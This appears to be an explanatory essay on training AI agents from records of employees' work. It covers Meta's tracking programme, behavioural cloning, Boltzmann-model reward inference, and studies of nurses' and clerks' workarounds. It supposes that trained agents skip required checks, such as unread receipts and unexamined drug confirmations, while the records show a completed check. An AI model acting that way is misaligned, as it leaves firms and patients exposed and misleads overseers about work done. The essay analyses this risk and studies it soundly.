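# What AI agents learn from records of work that contain human shortcuts

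## How records of work become training data

Companies have begun to train AI agents (models that carry out tasks in software, step by step) on records of employees at work. Monitoring software logs what people click, type and decide, and a developer trains a model on the logs until it can operate the same programs by itself. These records show how people actually work, including the checks they skip and the approvals they give without reading. The trained agent may repeat those shortcuts, exaggerate them or drop them. Which it does depends a good deal on the training method and its assumptions about the people in the logs.

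Meta started a programme of this kind, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), in April 2026. Its software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on US employees' work computers, within a designated list of applications and websites (Roytburg 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, citing Reuters). The reason, according to an internal memo, was that Meta's models struggled with basic operations such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson similarly said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]".

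Meta wanted agents to do more than use dropdown menus. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, wrote that agents would one day "primarily do the work", while employees would steer them, check their output and help them improve. On April 30 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", according to leaked audio that Common Dreams reported. The first memo had told employees that they could help just by doing their daily work, so Meta was collecting records of ordinary work rather than demonstrations of correct procedure. Someone who would probably follow the manual when recording a training video may not follow it four hours into a queue of expense claims.

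Staff objected at once, mostly over privacy and jobs. They asked what would happen to health and financial details the tool could observe on Gmail, and whether they could opt out. Bosworth replied that there was no opt-out on a work laptop. In the same week, according to Platformer, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that employees put up flyers against the programme in at least five US offices on May 12. A petition to scrap it eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures.

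In June Meta relaxed the tracking, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. On June 22 Meta halted the tool altogether because anyone in the company could read sensitive employee data. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the exposed material included private conversations and performance data, and that Meta's first fix failed. Bosworth later said in an interview that a researcher working "downstream" with the data had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

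By mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Whether any model learned from the recordings is unclear. Stan (2026) wrote in June, in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, that they were going into Meta's models as training data, but Business Standard wrote in September that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it trained anything on them. It is safe to say that Meta collected the recordings to train models and that at least one researcher had worked on them. The case is therefore good evidence of how a large company gathers such data, but it doesn't show what an agent learns from it.

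### What a trace contains

A workplace trace is a time-ordered record of what a worker did in software. The most detailed traces contain screenshots and timestamped cursor positions, clicks and keystrokes. Less detailed traces contain database events, such as user 12 opening invoice 4471 at 10:42:07 and approving it at 10:42:11. MCI covered more than 200 applications and websites, and internal materials described by The Next Web listed email contents, chat messages, browsing history, clipboard actions and code changes among the data it might capture.

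A trace records how someone did a piece of work. According to Roytburg, OpenAI reportedly asked contractors in January 2026 to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, but finished documents like those give a model the result and very little of the process. A ledger of approved invoices looks the same whether or not anyone opened the receipts, while a trace of the approvals shows whether someone did. This detail makes traces valuable for teaching an agent how to work, but it also brings human shortcuts into the training data. The clicks that could teach a model to operate a dropdown menu also record which option the clerk chose.

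Shortcuts are hard to find in a trace because a skipped check leaves no event. An analyst can only spot one by comparing the trace with the prescribed procedure, and even then the gap may have an innocent cause. The clerk may have had a paper receipt, phoned the supplier, or used a program the recorder didn't cover. The recorder may also have been off. heise's *After protests* reports that some Meta employees repeatedly ignored the consent request and others found ways to disable the tool in their device settings. The June memo also promised that the system would summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed. This improves privacy, but a summary such as "approved 40 invoices" would hide the difference between a careful clerk and a careless one.

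A trace also seldom contains the worker's reasons or an outcome label, which is a separate record of whether the work turned out well. An overpayment, for example, may come to light months later, if at all, in an audit recorded in a different system. Unless the audit result is linked to the trace, a model has only the worker's behaviour to learn from.

### From trace to agent

The most direct method is behavioural cloning: training a policy to predict the next action of the demonstrator, the person whose recorded behaviour the model learns from. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. During training the model looks at the screen and the recent history, assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, and incurs a penalty that grows as the probability of the action the person really took gets smaller. Suppose that in one kind of situation people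 leave out a step in a fraction *p* of cases, and that the model gives the omission probability *q*. The average penalty is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

Setting its derivative to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), and hence *q* = *p*. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the cloned agent's probability of omitting the step converges to the frequency with which people omitted it, whatever their reason. The agent's behavior then depends on how the developer turns probabilities into actions. If the agent samples actions according to their probabilities, it omits the step as often as the people did. If it always takes the most likely action, it omits the step every time when *p* is above one half and never when *p* is below.

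Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the objective that would explain a person's behaviour. The developer chooses a set of candidate reward functions, which assign a number to every action or outcome, and a model of how a person with a given objective behaves. An algorithm scores each candidate by how probable it makes the recorded actions. In a separate stage, the developer trains an agent to maximise the inferred reward.

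The reward inferred from records of work depends almost entirely on the assumed model of how people behave. If the model assumes that people always do what is best by their own objective, it implies that a check they habitually skip is not worth doing. The usual weaker assumption, the Boltzmann model, allows for mistakes but treats serious ones as rarer than minor ones. An agent that optimises the inferred reward has no reason to mix actions, so a small error in that reward can make it always check or never check, depending on which option scores slightly higher.

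Traces can also become written instructions. A language model reads a batch of traces and writes rules, or a short document that developers often call a skill, for an agent to consult while it works. If clerks commonly omit a step, its inclusion in the document depends on the request and on what the model has already learned about the job. The model will probably leave the step out if it is asked to describe what the clerks do, but may restore it from general knowledge of bookkeeping if asked how the task should be done. It may equally restore a step that the staff dropped for good reason. A manager can at least read the document and delete a line, which is not possible with the millions or billions of numbers that make up a cloned policy.

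Developers can combine these methods, for instance by cloning first and then training further on outcome labels. The combination matters for shortcuts because the labels give some measure of whether the omitted step was useful, which the trace lacks.

### Slips and shortcuts

Recorded work departs from procedure for different reasons, and a company would want an agent to treat slips and shortcuts differently. A slip is an unintended mistake that the worker would correct on noticing it, such as pressing Approve one row too low or typing 1,900 for 1,090. A shortcut is the omission or replacement of a prescribed step to save time or effort. A worker who is shown a recording of their own shortcut may be embarrassed or defend it, but they won't be surprised.

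Some shortcuts harm the organisation, such as approving an invoice without looking at the receipt when receipts regularly expose overcharging. Others improve on a bad procedure. Suppose the manual tells clerks to retype each supplier's address into a second form, and nobody has used the form since the firm changed its software. A clerk who skips the form saves time without harming the firm, while an agent that followed the manual and filled it in would waste money. We therefore can't tell which shortcuts are harmful from the manual alone. A shortcut is harmful if the firm would want the skipped step done, knowing what it costs and what it prevents.

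The log does not record the costs and benefits of skipping a step. Skipping a useless form and skipping a useful receipt both leave a missing event, so a model trained only on events cannot distinguish them. Slips are somewhat easier to identify because people often undo them a few seconds later, and the log records the reversal.

More data reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Random errors vary from case to case, so if one approval in fifty lands on the wrong row, the forty-nine correct ones outweigh it. A systematic error recurs in the same direction in the same situation, often across many workers, so a bigger log contains more instances of it. Slips are mostly random, although a badly laid-out form can make everyone slip the same way. Harmful shortcuts tend to be systematic, because clerks who face the same incentives save effort in the same ways.

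### The invoice example

We can compare methods on the same facts by using one invented case. A clerk receives suppliers' invoices on a screen. The firm's procedure is to open the receipt and check that it matches the invoice before approving the invoice. In the log, the clerk approves 80 percent of invoices without opening the receipt.

Each check costs the firm $1 of the clerk's time and prevents $3 of expected loss, so the firm wants it done every time. The clerk bears the effort of checking but none of the loss, because overpayments come out of the firm's account. Over 1,000 invoices, the clerk skips 800 checks. This saves $800 of time but lets through $2,400 of expected loss, leaving the firm $1,600 worse off.

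The $3 is an expected value, so it might come from one invoice in a hundred that overcharges by $300. In that case, ninety-nine out of a hundred unchecked approvals turn out fine, and the log of an ordinary morning shows no sign that anything is wrong.

This example assumes that the receipt opens only inside the recorded software, so if no opening is recorded, the clerk did not check the receipt. It also assumes that the invoices look alike until the clerk opens the receipt, so the clerk cannot be saving the checks for suspicious ones. If the clerk could spot suspicious invoices beforehand, skipping 80 percent of the checks might be expert triage, and the firm would want an agent to copy it.

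### Amplify, reproduce, filter

Comparing how often the demonstrators took a shortcut with how often the trained agent takes it in the same situations shows how training affected the shortcut. If the clerk skips 80 percent of checks, the agent amplifies the shortcut if it skips 95 percent, reproduces it at 80 percent, and filters it at 30 percent. Measured rates vary from sample to sample, so an agent counts as reproducing the shortcut if its rate matches the clerk's within sampling error. On a test of 400 invoices, the standard error around an 80 percent rate is 2 percentage points, so an agent that skipped 78 percent would count as reproducing the shortcut, while one that skipped 70 percent would not.

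Filtering is good news for the invoice check and bad news for the obsolete address form, where it brings a pointless step back.

The comparison has to cover the same situations because clerks may skip the check more often on some invoices than on others. Suppose clerks at a different firm skip it on 90 percent of small invoices and 40 percent of large ones, and four fifths of the invoices are small. The overall rate is again 80 percent. An agent that copied these clerks perfectly but handled only large invoices would skip 40 percent of its checks. Someone who compared that figure with the clerks' overall rate would wrongly conclude that the agent had halved the problem.

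The comparison also has to start from the log as recorded, because cleaning the data can itself change the rate. Bosworth said in the interview that Meta's programme had gathered too much of the same thing, which "gets collapsed into one example, basically", and that "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing". Suppose a data pipeline did that to the clerk's 1,000 invoices. The 800 bare approvals are almost identical as sequences of clicks, so they might merge into a single example, while the 200 approvals with receipts might mostly survive because the scrolling and the document differ each time. The agent would then train on data in which nearly every approval includes a check. The pipeline would have removed most instances of the shortcut without identifying them as shortcuts.

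## What field studies show about shortcuts and the traces they leave

The clerk who skips 80 percent of checks is hypothetical, but researchers have counted similar behaviour in hospitals and purchasing offices. They mostly study workarounds, a broader category than shortcuts. If a nurse gives a drug without scanning it because the barcode is torn, that is a workaround but not a shortcut. Skipping an intact barcode to save time is a shortcut, though it can leave the same record.

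### Nurses and barcode scanners

Many hospitals use barcodes to catch medication errors at the bedside. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the system raises an alert if they don't match the order. The nurse can then correct the mistake or override the alert and give a reason. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined two such systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006.

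Medication errors are a sensitive subject, so the team combined five methods. They made 62 structured observations of nurses giving drugs and shadowed 31 nurses. They interviewed 29 nurses, as well as pharmacists and managers, and attended staff meetings about the system. At one hospital they joined a formal risk analysis, which listed 202 ways the medication process could fail, 92 of them involving the barcodes. They also analysed a month of override logs from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 drug administrations.

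They found 15 kinds of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the wristband or comparing the drug's label with the order. One reverses the order of steps, in which the nurse records a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven change a step or add an unauthorised one. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves, and scanned the copies instead of the wristbands. When a dose came in several packages, some nurses scanned one package several times. Some muted the alarms.

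The team traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands, short staffing and sleeping patients. One workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, had 19 probable causes, so someone who sees only the missing scan can't tell which one caused it.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the medications they charted and 4.2 percent of the patients. Koppel and colleagues warn that these rates do not measure how often nurses used workarounds. They include overrides by nurses who had little choice because a barcode was unreadable. They also leave out nurses who scanned a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb, because that scan matches and needs no override.

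The reasons that nurses entered are not much help either. Nurses put roughly three quarters of the medication overrides under a general category for drugs that would not scan, which did not specify the fault. They put only 35 under scanning being slower or harder than other methods, although the researchers attributed most workarounds to saving time. Nurses are probably reluctant to record that they overrode the system because they were in a hurry.

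Scanning does catch mistakes. Over a later year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient, nearly four for every 1,000 administrations or identifications. At that rate, a nurse who skipped a scan would usually have seen no bad result, much like the clerk with the unread receipts. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it doesn't show how much the skipped scans caused.

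### Purchasing offices

Outmazgin and Soffer (2014), in *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds*, counted workarounds in office work. In 25 earlier interviews, employees had described six kinds of deliberate deviation from procedure. The researchers then searched for these in event logs (traces made up of database events) from three organisations. The logs covered 41,325 cases from five purchasing processes over two years. Four of the six kinds were detectable.

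| Organisation and process | Cases | Bypassed a step | Changed data after the decision | Acted outside their role | Reported work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic body, purchase approval | 3,688 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Manufacturer, purchase approval | 6,920 | 53.2% | 8.8% | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Manufacturer, ordering | 4,211 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 24.4% | 12.6% |
| Medical importer, purchase approval | 21,289 | 75.3% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 68.1% |
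| Medical importer, ordering | 5,217 | 11.9% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 4.1% |

One case can appear in several columns. Shortcut rates vary widely: employees bypassed a step in 5 percent of purchase approvals at one organisation and in 75 percent at another. A developer therefore can't assume a typical rate for a new client's logs. A rate of 80 percent, as in the invoice example, is high but plausible.

### Why people take shortcuts

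Saving time is the most common explanation for shortcuts, and the purchasing logs support it. Across 20 activities, Outmazgin and Soffer found a correlation of 0.61 between an activity's share of the total process time and how often employees bypassed it. The sample is small and comes from only five processes, but the hospital evidence also supports this explanation. Koppel and colleagues linked slow or difficult scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds they identified. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, also lists time pressure among the causes, and counts skipping the wristband check as a workaround when nurses do so because of the time it takes.

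Faulty tools also often cause shortcuts. In the barcode study, some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, and some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review published in 2025, still lists missing barcodes, poor network connections and a slow multistep workflow as barriers.

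Employees also respond to what their employer measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose our clerk spends time *t*₁ checking invoices, which nobody measures, and time *t*₂ approving them, which the firm counts. The firm pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus α per unit of measured work. The clerk's cost of effort, *C*, depends only on the total time worked, so the clerk maximises

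β + α*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Moving an hour from checking to approving raises the clerk's pay by α but leaves the total time, and so the total effort, unchanged. With any positive bonus, the clerk therefore does no checking. With no bonus, the clerk is indifferent between the two tasks and will divide the time as the firm asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, so they will do some work for a fixed wage. They prove that a fixed wage beats every contract with a linear bonus if the job is worthless to the employer without the unmeasured task.

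The result is stark because the model treats an hour of one task as a perfect substitute for an hour of the other. In a more general version, one task can make the other easier, so rewarding the measured task can help the unmeasured one. For example, a clerk who has to open a receipt to copy a tax number has already done part of the check. The simple model also leaves out any preference for doing the job properly, which most nurses presumably have. Still, its basic prediction is plausible for a clerk with a quota of approvals per hour, and that clerk's log would contain plenty of approvals, which are easy to log and reward because they are easy to count.

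Payment can distort records. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) cites a study of stroke diagnoses in two New England states in the 1980s. After reimbursement began to depend on the diagnosis, the share of diagnoses with the more severe and better-paid code rose from 28 to 72 percent. A model trained on the later records would learn to diagnose severe strokes at a rate that partly reflects the higher payment.

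Alter reviewed more than 300 articles and concluded that workarounds range from fraud to practices that management wants. One company's software could not issue a purchase order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a supplier offered something free. Engineers who knew that their software gave wrong answers for hot pipes entered the pipes as cold. Some managers expected staff to work around outdated software so that the firm could offer new billing plans. An agent would do the job worse without these workarounds, but if it simply copied them, it would keep entering false temperatures even after someone fixed the software.

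*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) describes employees as weighing the risks of a workaround against its benefits, which may go to the employee, the firm or both. Someone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell how much of it reflects burdens on the worker and how much reflects the firm's aims.

van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, followed ten workarounds in healthcare over time. Workers seemed to adopt them out of individual need, not because one person's discovery had spread. If so, a developer can't remove a shortcut from the records by leaving out the logs of whoever started it. Some of the ten stayed stable while others changed suddenly or temporarily, so one month's log may be misleading about how often workers use a shortcut.

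### Finding shortcuts in event logs

Process mining means analysing event logs to work out how an organisation really carries out its processes. Outmazgin and Soffer used commercial process mining software and wrote a rule for each kind of workaround. Their rule for a bypassed step flags a case if it includes an activity but none of the activities that should come immediately before it has occurred. The rule would flag a purchase request that someone closed before anyone had authorised or declined it.

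Another rule flags a long delay followed by implausibly fast steps. In one case the director's approval took more than 15 days, and the two remaining steps took less than a minute each. The staff had probably gone ahead without the approval and filled in the record after the approval arrived. The rule needs thresholds for "too long" and "too fast", which an analyst can estimate from the log. The rule for people acting outside their role needs a separate list of who should do what, since the software evidently allowed those actions.

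Two kinds of workaround had no general pattern to search for. In the first, employees sometimes split a large purchase into several small ones to stay below the threshold for extra approval, and each purchase looks compliant. In the second, they created fictitious records. A secretary in one student admissions office could not book an interview for a candidate who had not registered, so she did the registration herself and assigned the candidate to an imaginary Room 1000. An analyst can find these cases only if someone explains what Room 1000 means.

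Writing such rules takes knowledge of the workplace. The SWORD framework makes this easier by ranking cases by how far they depart from the average, for instance in duration or number of people involved, so that an expert can review the most unusual ones. Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the LongSWORD*, extended it to two industrial firms and added two patterns that compare cases with each other, which is necessary for catching split purchases. But ranking by unusualness can miss shortcuts in training data when they are common. At the medical importer, three quarters of approvals bypassed a step, so the compliant cases are the unusual ones.

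*Machine learning in business process management* (2024) describes a machine-learning detector for workarounds that Weinzierl and colleagues built in 2022. One neural network removes noisy cases, and another sorts the rest into classes of workaround. The second network needs labelled examples, but no suitable labelled log existed, so the researchers planted artificial workarounds in real logs. The detector's accuracy therefore applies to workarounds that the researchers designed, and may be lower for those that employees invent.

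It is hard to measure how accurately a method detects real workarounds, because someone first has to find out which cases contain one. Outmazgin and Soffer's percentages count cases that match a pattern, so they may include cases with no workaround, and they omit workarounds that the patterns miss. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a case study of a small or medium-sized company, found that incomplete descriptions of the official process hindered detection and that people had to interpret the results. Correctly detecting a deviation also doesn't show whether it was a good idea, a question that *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (2025) addresses.

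### Checks without events, and events without checks

Outside the simplified invoice example, a missing event seldom proves that a check was skipped. A nurse may recognise a patient she has looked after all week, which leaves no record. Records can also be wrong about what was done. Koppel and colleagues describe hospitals that required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, where the second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking. Alter cites social workers who logged cases as completed while still holding them for review.

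A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the share of invoices that the clerk really checks, *v* the probability that a real check leaves an event, and *f* the probability that the event appears without a check. The share of invoices with a logged event is

*ℓ* = *cv* + (1 − *c*)*f*

The log shows only *ℓ*. An *ℓ* of 0.2 fits a clerk who checks every invoice but reads four fifths of the receipts on paper (*c* = 1, *v* = 0.2, *f* = 0). It fits equally well a clerk who checks nothing and opens a fifth of the receipts without reading them (*c* = 0, *f* = 0.2). A longer log would make the estimate of *ℓ* more precise but wouldn't help distinguish these two clerks.

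The missing numbers have to come from outside the log. If an observer finds that half of real checks leave an event, and that a tenth of unchecked invoices also have one, then *c* = (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 25 percent. This works only if people behave normally while someone watches, and Koppel and colleagues thought the nurses they observed might have followed the rules more closely than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals, which should reduce that problem. Detailed recordings also help. If a screen recording shows a receipt open for half a second, the clerk almost certainly didn't read it, but thirty seconds could be careful reading or a phone call.

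The clerk who reads receipts on paper checks every invoice, but the log shows the receipt being opened for only one in five. An agent cloned from this clerk will reproduce that rate exactly, and because it has no paper copy to read, it will leave 80 percent of invoices unchecked. An agent cloned from the second nurse will confirm drugs it has not examined, and the hospital's records will show a completed double check.

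## The Boltzmann model of an imperfect worker

Reward inference needs a model of how people fall short of their own objectives. The most common is the Boltzmann model, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability that a person chooses action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*b*))

Here *V*(*a*) is the value of *a* to the person, and the sum runs over every action *b* open to them. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches one. With two actions and β = 1, the person picks the worse one 27 percent of the time if it is worth 1 less, and 5 percent of the time if it is worth 3 less.

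Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives

ln(P(*a*)/P(*b*)) = β(*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*))

The worker's behaviour therefore shows only the differences in value multiplied by β. Adding 10 to every value leaves the probability of each choice the same, and so does doubling every value while halving β.

### From Luce's choice rule to reward inference

The formula goes back to a rule the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) sets out the mathematics. Each option has a positive number *v*, and a person chooses it with probability *v* divided by the sum of *v* over all the options. The odds of choosing tea over coffee are then the same whether or not milk is also available. Writing *v* as exp(β*V*) turns Luce's rule into the Boltzmann formula.

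In 1927 another psychologist, Louis Thurstone, had proposed that the value of each option fluctuates at random and that people pick whichever option is highest at that moment. Yellott proved that, if the fluctuations are independent and identically distributed, this theory matches Luce's rule for choices among three or more options only if the fluctuations follow a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve. So Luce's rule can describe both someone who sometimes picks the worse option and someone who always picks the best one by values that keep shifting.

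In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied the exponential formula to sequences of decisions. They defined the value of an action as the total reward a person would collect by taking it and acting optimally from then on. They assumed that the person is trying to maximise reward and that past actions don't affect how the person chooses in a given situation. The probability of a record is then the product of the probabilities of its individual actions, and Bayes' theorem turns this product into a probability for each candidate reward function.

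Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when several reward functions remain plausible, a learner minimises its expected loss by averaging them, weighted by their probabilities, and acting optimally for that average.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the formula to whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road at the start. Applying the formula at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Applying it to whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, because equally rewarding paths are equally likely.

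The model describes each path by counts of its features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and gives each feature a weight. Fitting the model adjusts the weights until the average counts it predicts equal those in the data. Many probability distributions would match these averages, and the method selects the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further preferences among paths. If one of the features is a skipped check, an agent that samples paths from the fitted model will, on average, skip checks as often as the clerks did. Reward inference amplifies a shortcut only if the developer then has the agent maximise the inferred reward.

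The team tested the model on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched 78.8 percent of the distance the driver covered, compared with 77.3 percent for the per-action model and 72.4 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. These margins are modest, but they show that a Boltzmann-type model can learn something useful from ordinary, imperfect work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the largest published application used 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

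### What the invoices imply

Inferring a reward means running the formula backwards, to find the values that best explain the recorded actions. In the invoice example there is only one unknown, the difference *d* between the value of skipping the check and the value of making it. The clerk skips 80 percent of checks, so the best-fitting value is

*d* = ln(0.8/0.2)/β = ln(4)/β

If β is 1, skipping is worth 1.39 more than checking. If β is 2, it is worth 0.69 more.

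Skipping a check saves the firm $1 and costs it $3, so *d* for the firm is −$2, which has the opposite sign from the value inferred from the clerk's choices. No positive β changes the inferred sign, because ln(4) divided by a positive number is positive. An 80 percent skip rate would fit *d* = −2 only if β were −0.69, which describes a clerk who tends to choose the worse option.

The inference may well describe the clerk correctly, who bears none of the loss, but it is a mistake to treat the clerk's objective as the firm's. If a check takes effort that the clerk values at $1, setting β to 1.39 recovers exactly that value.

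More data makes the estimate of *d* more precise but doesn't correct its sign. With β = 1, the standard error is about 0.08 after 1,000 invoices and 0.008 after 100,000. The data also quickly outweigh a strong prior. Suppose a developer starts with odds of a million to one that *d* is −2 rather than 1.39. If the clerk skips four checks in five, about a dozen invoices are enough to make 1.39 the more likely value. A good fit doesn't show that the estimate is right, because a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's frequency fits any behaviour perfectly, as Rawat and Rust point out.

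Records in which the stakes vary contain more information. Take the other firm, where clerks skip the check on 90 percent of small invoices and 40 percent of large ones. Suppose each check takes $1 of effort and prevents an expected loss of $2 on a small invoice and $10 on a large one. The model can then have two weights, one for effort and one for loss:

*d* = *w*₁ × effort saved − *w*₂ × loss risked

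With β = 1, *d* is ln(9), or 2.20, for small invoices and ln(2/3), or −0.41, for large ones. Solving the two equations gives *w*₁ = 2.85 and *w*₂ = 0.33. These clerks behave as if a dollar of the firm's money mattered about 11 percent as much to them as a dollar of their own effort. The ratio is the same for every β.

An agent that maximised this reward would skip every small invoice and check every large one. However, a developer who knew that the firm values a dollar of prevented loss and a dollar of effort equally could set the weights equal, and the agent would then check everything. This repair requires knowing how much loss a check prevents and how the firm wants to weigh that loss against effort, and the trace contains neither fact.

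### What four learners do with the same record

Developers often sharpen a cloned model by sampling at a "temperature" below one. This raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so an 80 percent skip rate becomes

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64/0.68 = 94 percent

In the Boltzmann formula, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling β.

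The table compares four agents trained on the original clerk and on a more careful clerk who skips only 20 percent of checks. The net loss is the firm's total loss over 1,000 invoices, at $2 per skipped check.

| Agent | Skips, trained on the 80% clerk | Net loss | Skips, trained on the 20% clerk | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone that samples | 80% | $1,600 | 20% | $400 |
| Clone sharpened to temperature 0.5 | 94% | $1,882 | 6% | $118 |
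| Clone that takes the likeliest action | 100% | $2,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Agent that maximises the inferred reward | 100% | $2,000 | 0% | $0 |

Only the first agent reproduces the clerk's rate. The other three amplify a shortcut that the clerk takes most of the time and filter one that the clerk takes occasionally. This filtering may partly explain why some chess models outplay the people whose games they learned from, since a model that picks the most popular move avoids any blunder that most players avoid.

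Sharpening moves behaviour towards whatever is most common in each situation, good or bad, so it would also bring back the obsolete address form if only a minority of clerks had stopped filling it in. At the firm with small and large invoices, a clone that can see the invoice size and takes the most likely action will skip the check on every small invoice and check every large one. Its overall skip rate is 80 percent, the same as the clerks', although it skips more small invoices than they do and no large ones.

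When there are more than two actions, the most likely one may be taken less than half the time. Suppose clerks open the receipt for 40 percent of invoices, approve 30 percent without opening it, and pass 30 percent to a colleague without opening it. An agent that always takes the most likely action will open every receipt, even though the clerks left most of them unopened. If the log grouped the last two actions under one label, the agent would never open a receipt, because that label would cover 60 percent of invoices.

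### Habits

The standard Boltzmann model assumes that, once a person's values and situation are fixed, their past choices don't affect their next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with someone who can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the shortest. The person takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is known and fixed, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence.

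Their remedy is to apply the exponential formula to policies instead of actions or paths:

P(π) ∝ exp(β*J*(π))

Here π is a complete policy and *J*(π) is the average total reward it would earn, with later rewards discounted. The model starts by giving more weight to policies with higher *J*(π). Each observed action then shifts weight towards the policies that would have produced it, so four mornings on route A make route A the best prediction for the fifth.

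In a simplified case with two kinds of clerk, one or two skipped checks can sharply raise the predicted probability of another. Suppose 10 percent of clerks skip 95 percent of their checks, and the rest skip 5 percent. The probability that an unknown clerk skips a check is 14 percent. After one skip, the predicted probability that the same clerk skips the next check is 66 percent, and after two it is 93 percent. A model that treats errors as independent and starts from the same rate would still predict 14 percent.

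The space of all policies is too large to enumerate, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated it with a neural network. The network receives the current situation and a list of random numbers, and each list makes it behave as a different policy. They trained it to produce policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another. Next they sampled 50,000 policies and recorded each one playing. They then trained a second network on these recordings to predict a player's next action from what the player had done so far. None of this required human data, because they already knew the reward.

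The method was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as behavioural cloning, which had been trained on a separate set of human games.

Most recorded actions in Overcooked were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model could score well in this comparison by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the standard model did better and came closer to the other two, but still trailed them. They also trained cooking partners on each model of human play. Partners trained on the new model did consistently better than those trained on the standard one, but these tests paired them with a cloned model of a human player.

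In workplace traces, repeated choices by one person are not independent evidence. A thousand skipped checks may reflect one habit a clerk formed in the first week, and a model that counts them as a thousand separate judgements will be far too confident that checking is worthless. Modelling whole policies rather than separate choices should reduce this overconfidence, but it does not remove the bias. Better policies are still more probable under the model, so a habit of skipping still counts as some evidence that skipping is good. If fifty clerks form the same habit because they face the same quota, that evidence becomes strong again.

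Unlike an invoice log, Overcooked also has a known score, so the model could separate a player's quirks from the aim of the game. Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to improve reward inference but left that to future work.

### Options the worker did not have

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over the actions available to the person, and a developer has to guess which actions those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A learner that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

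The same mistake can reverse the conclusion about the invoices. Suppose the receipt fails to load for 75 percent of them, so the clerk can only approve those without checking, and the clerk checks 80 percent of the rest. The log shows checks on 20 percent of all invoices, as before. A developer who assumes that every receipt was available will infer that skipping is worth ln(4)/β more than checking. Using only the invoices where the clerk had a choice, the developer would instead infer that checking is worth ln(4)/β more. The hospital study by Koppel and colleagues found many comparable cases, such as unreadable barcodes and dead scanner batteries.

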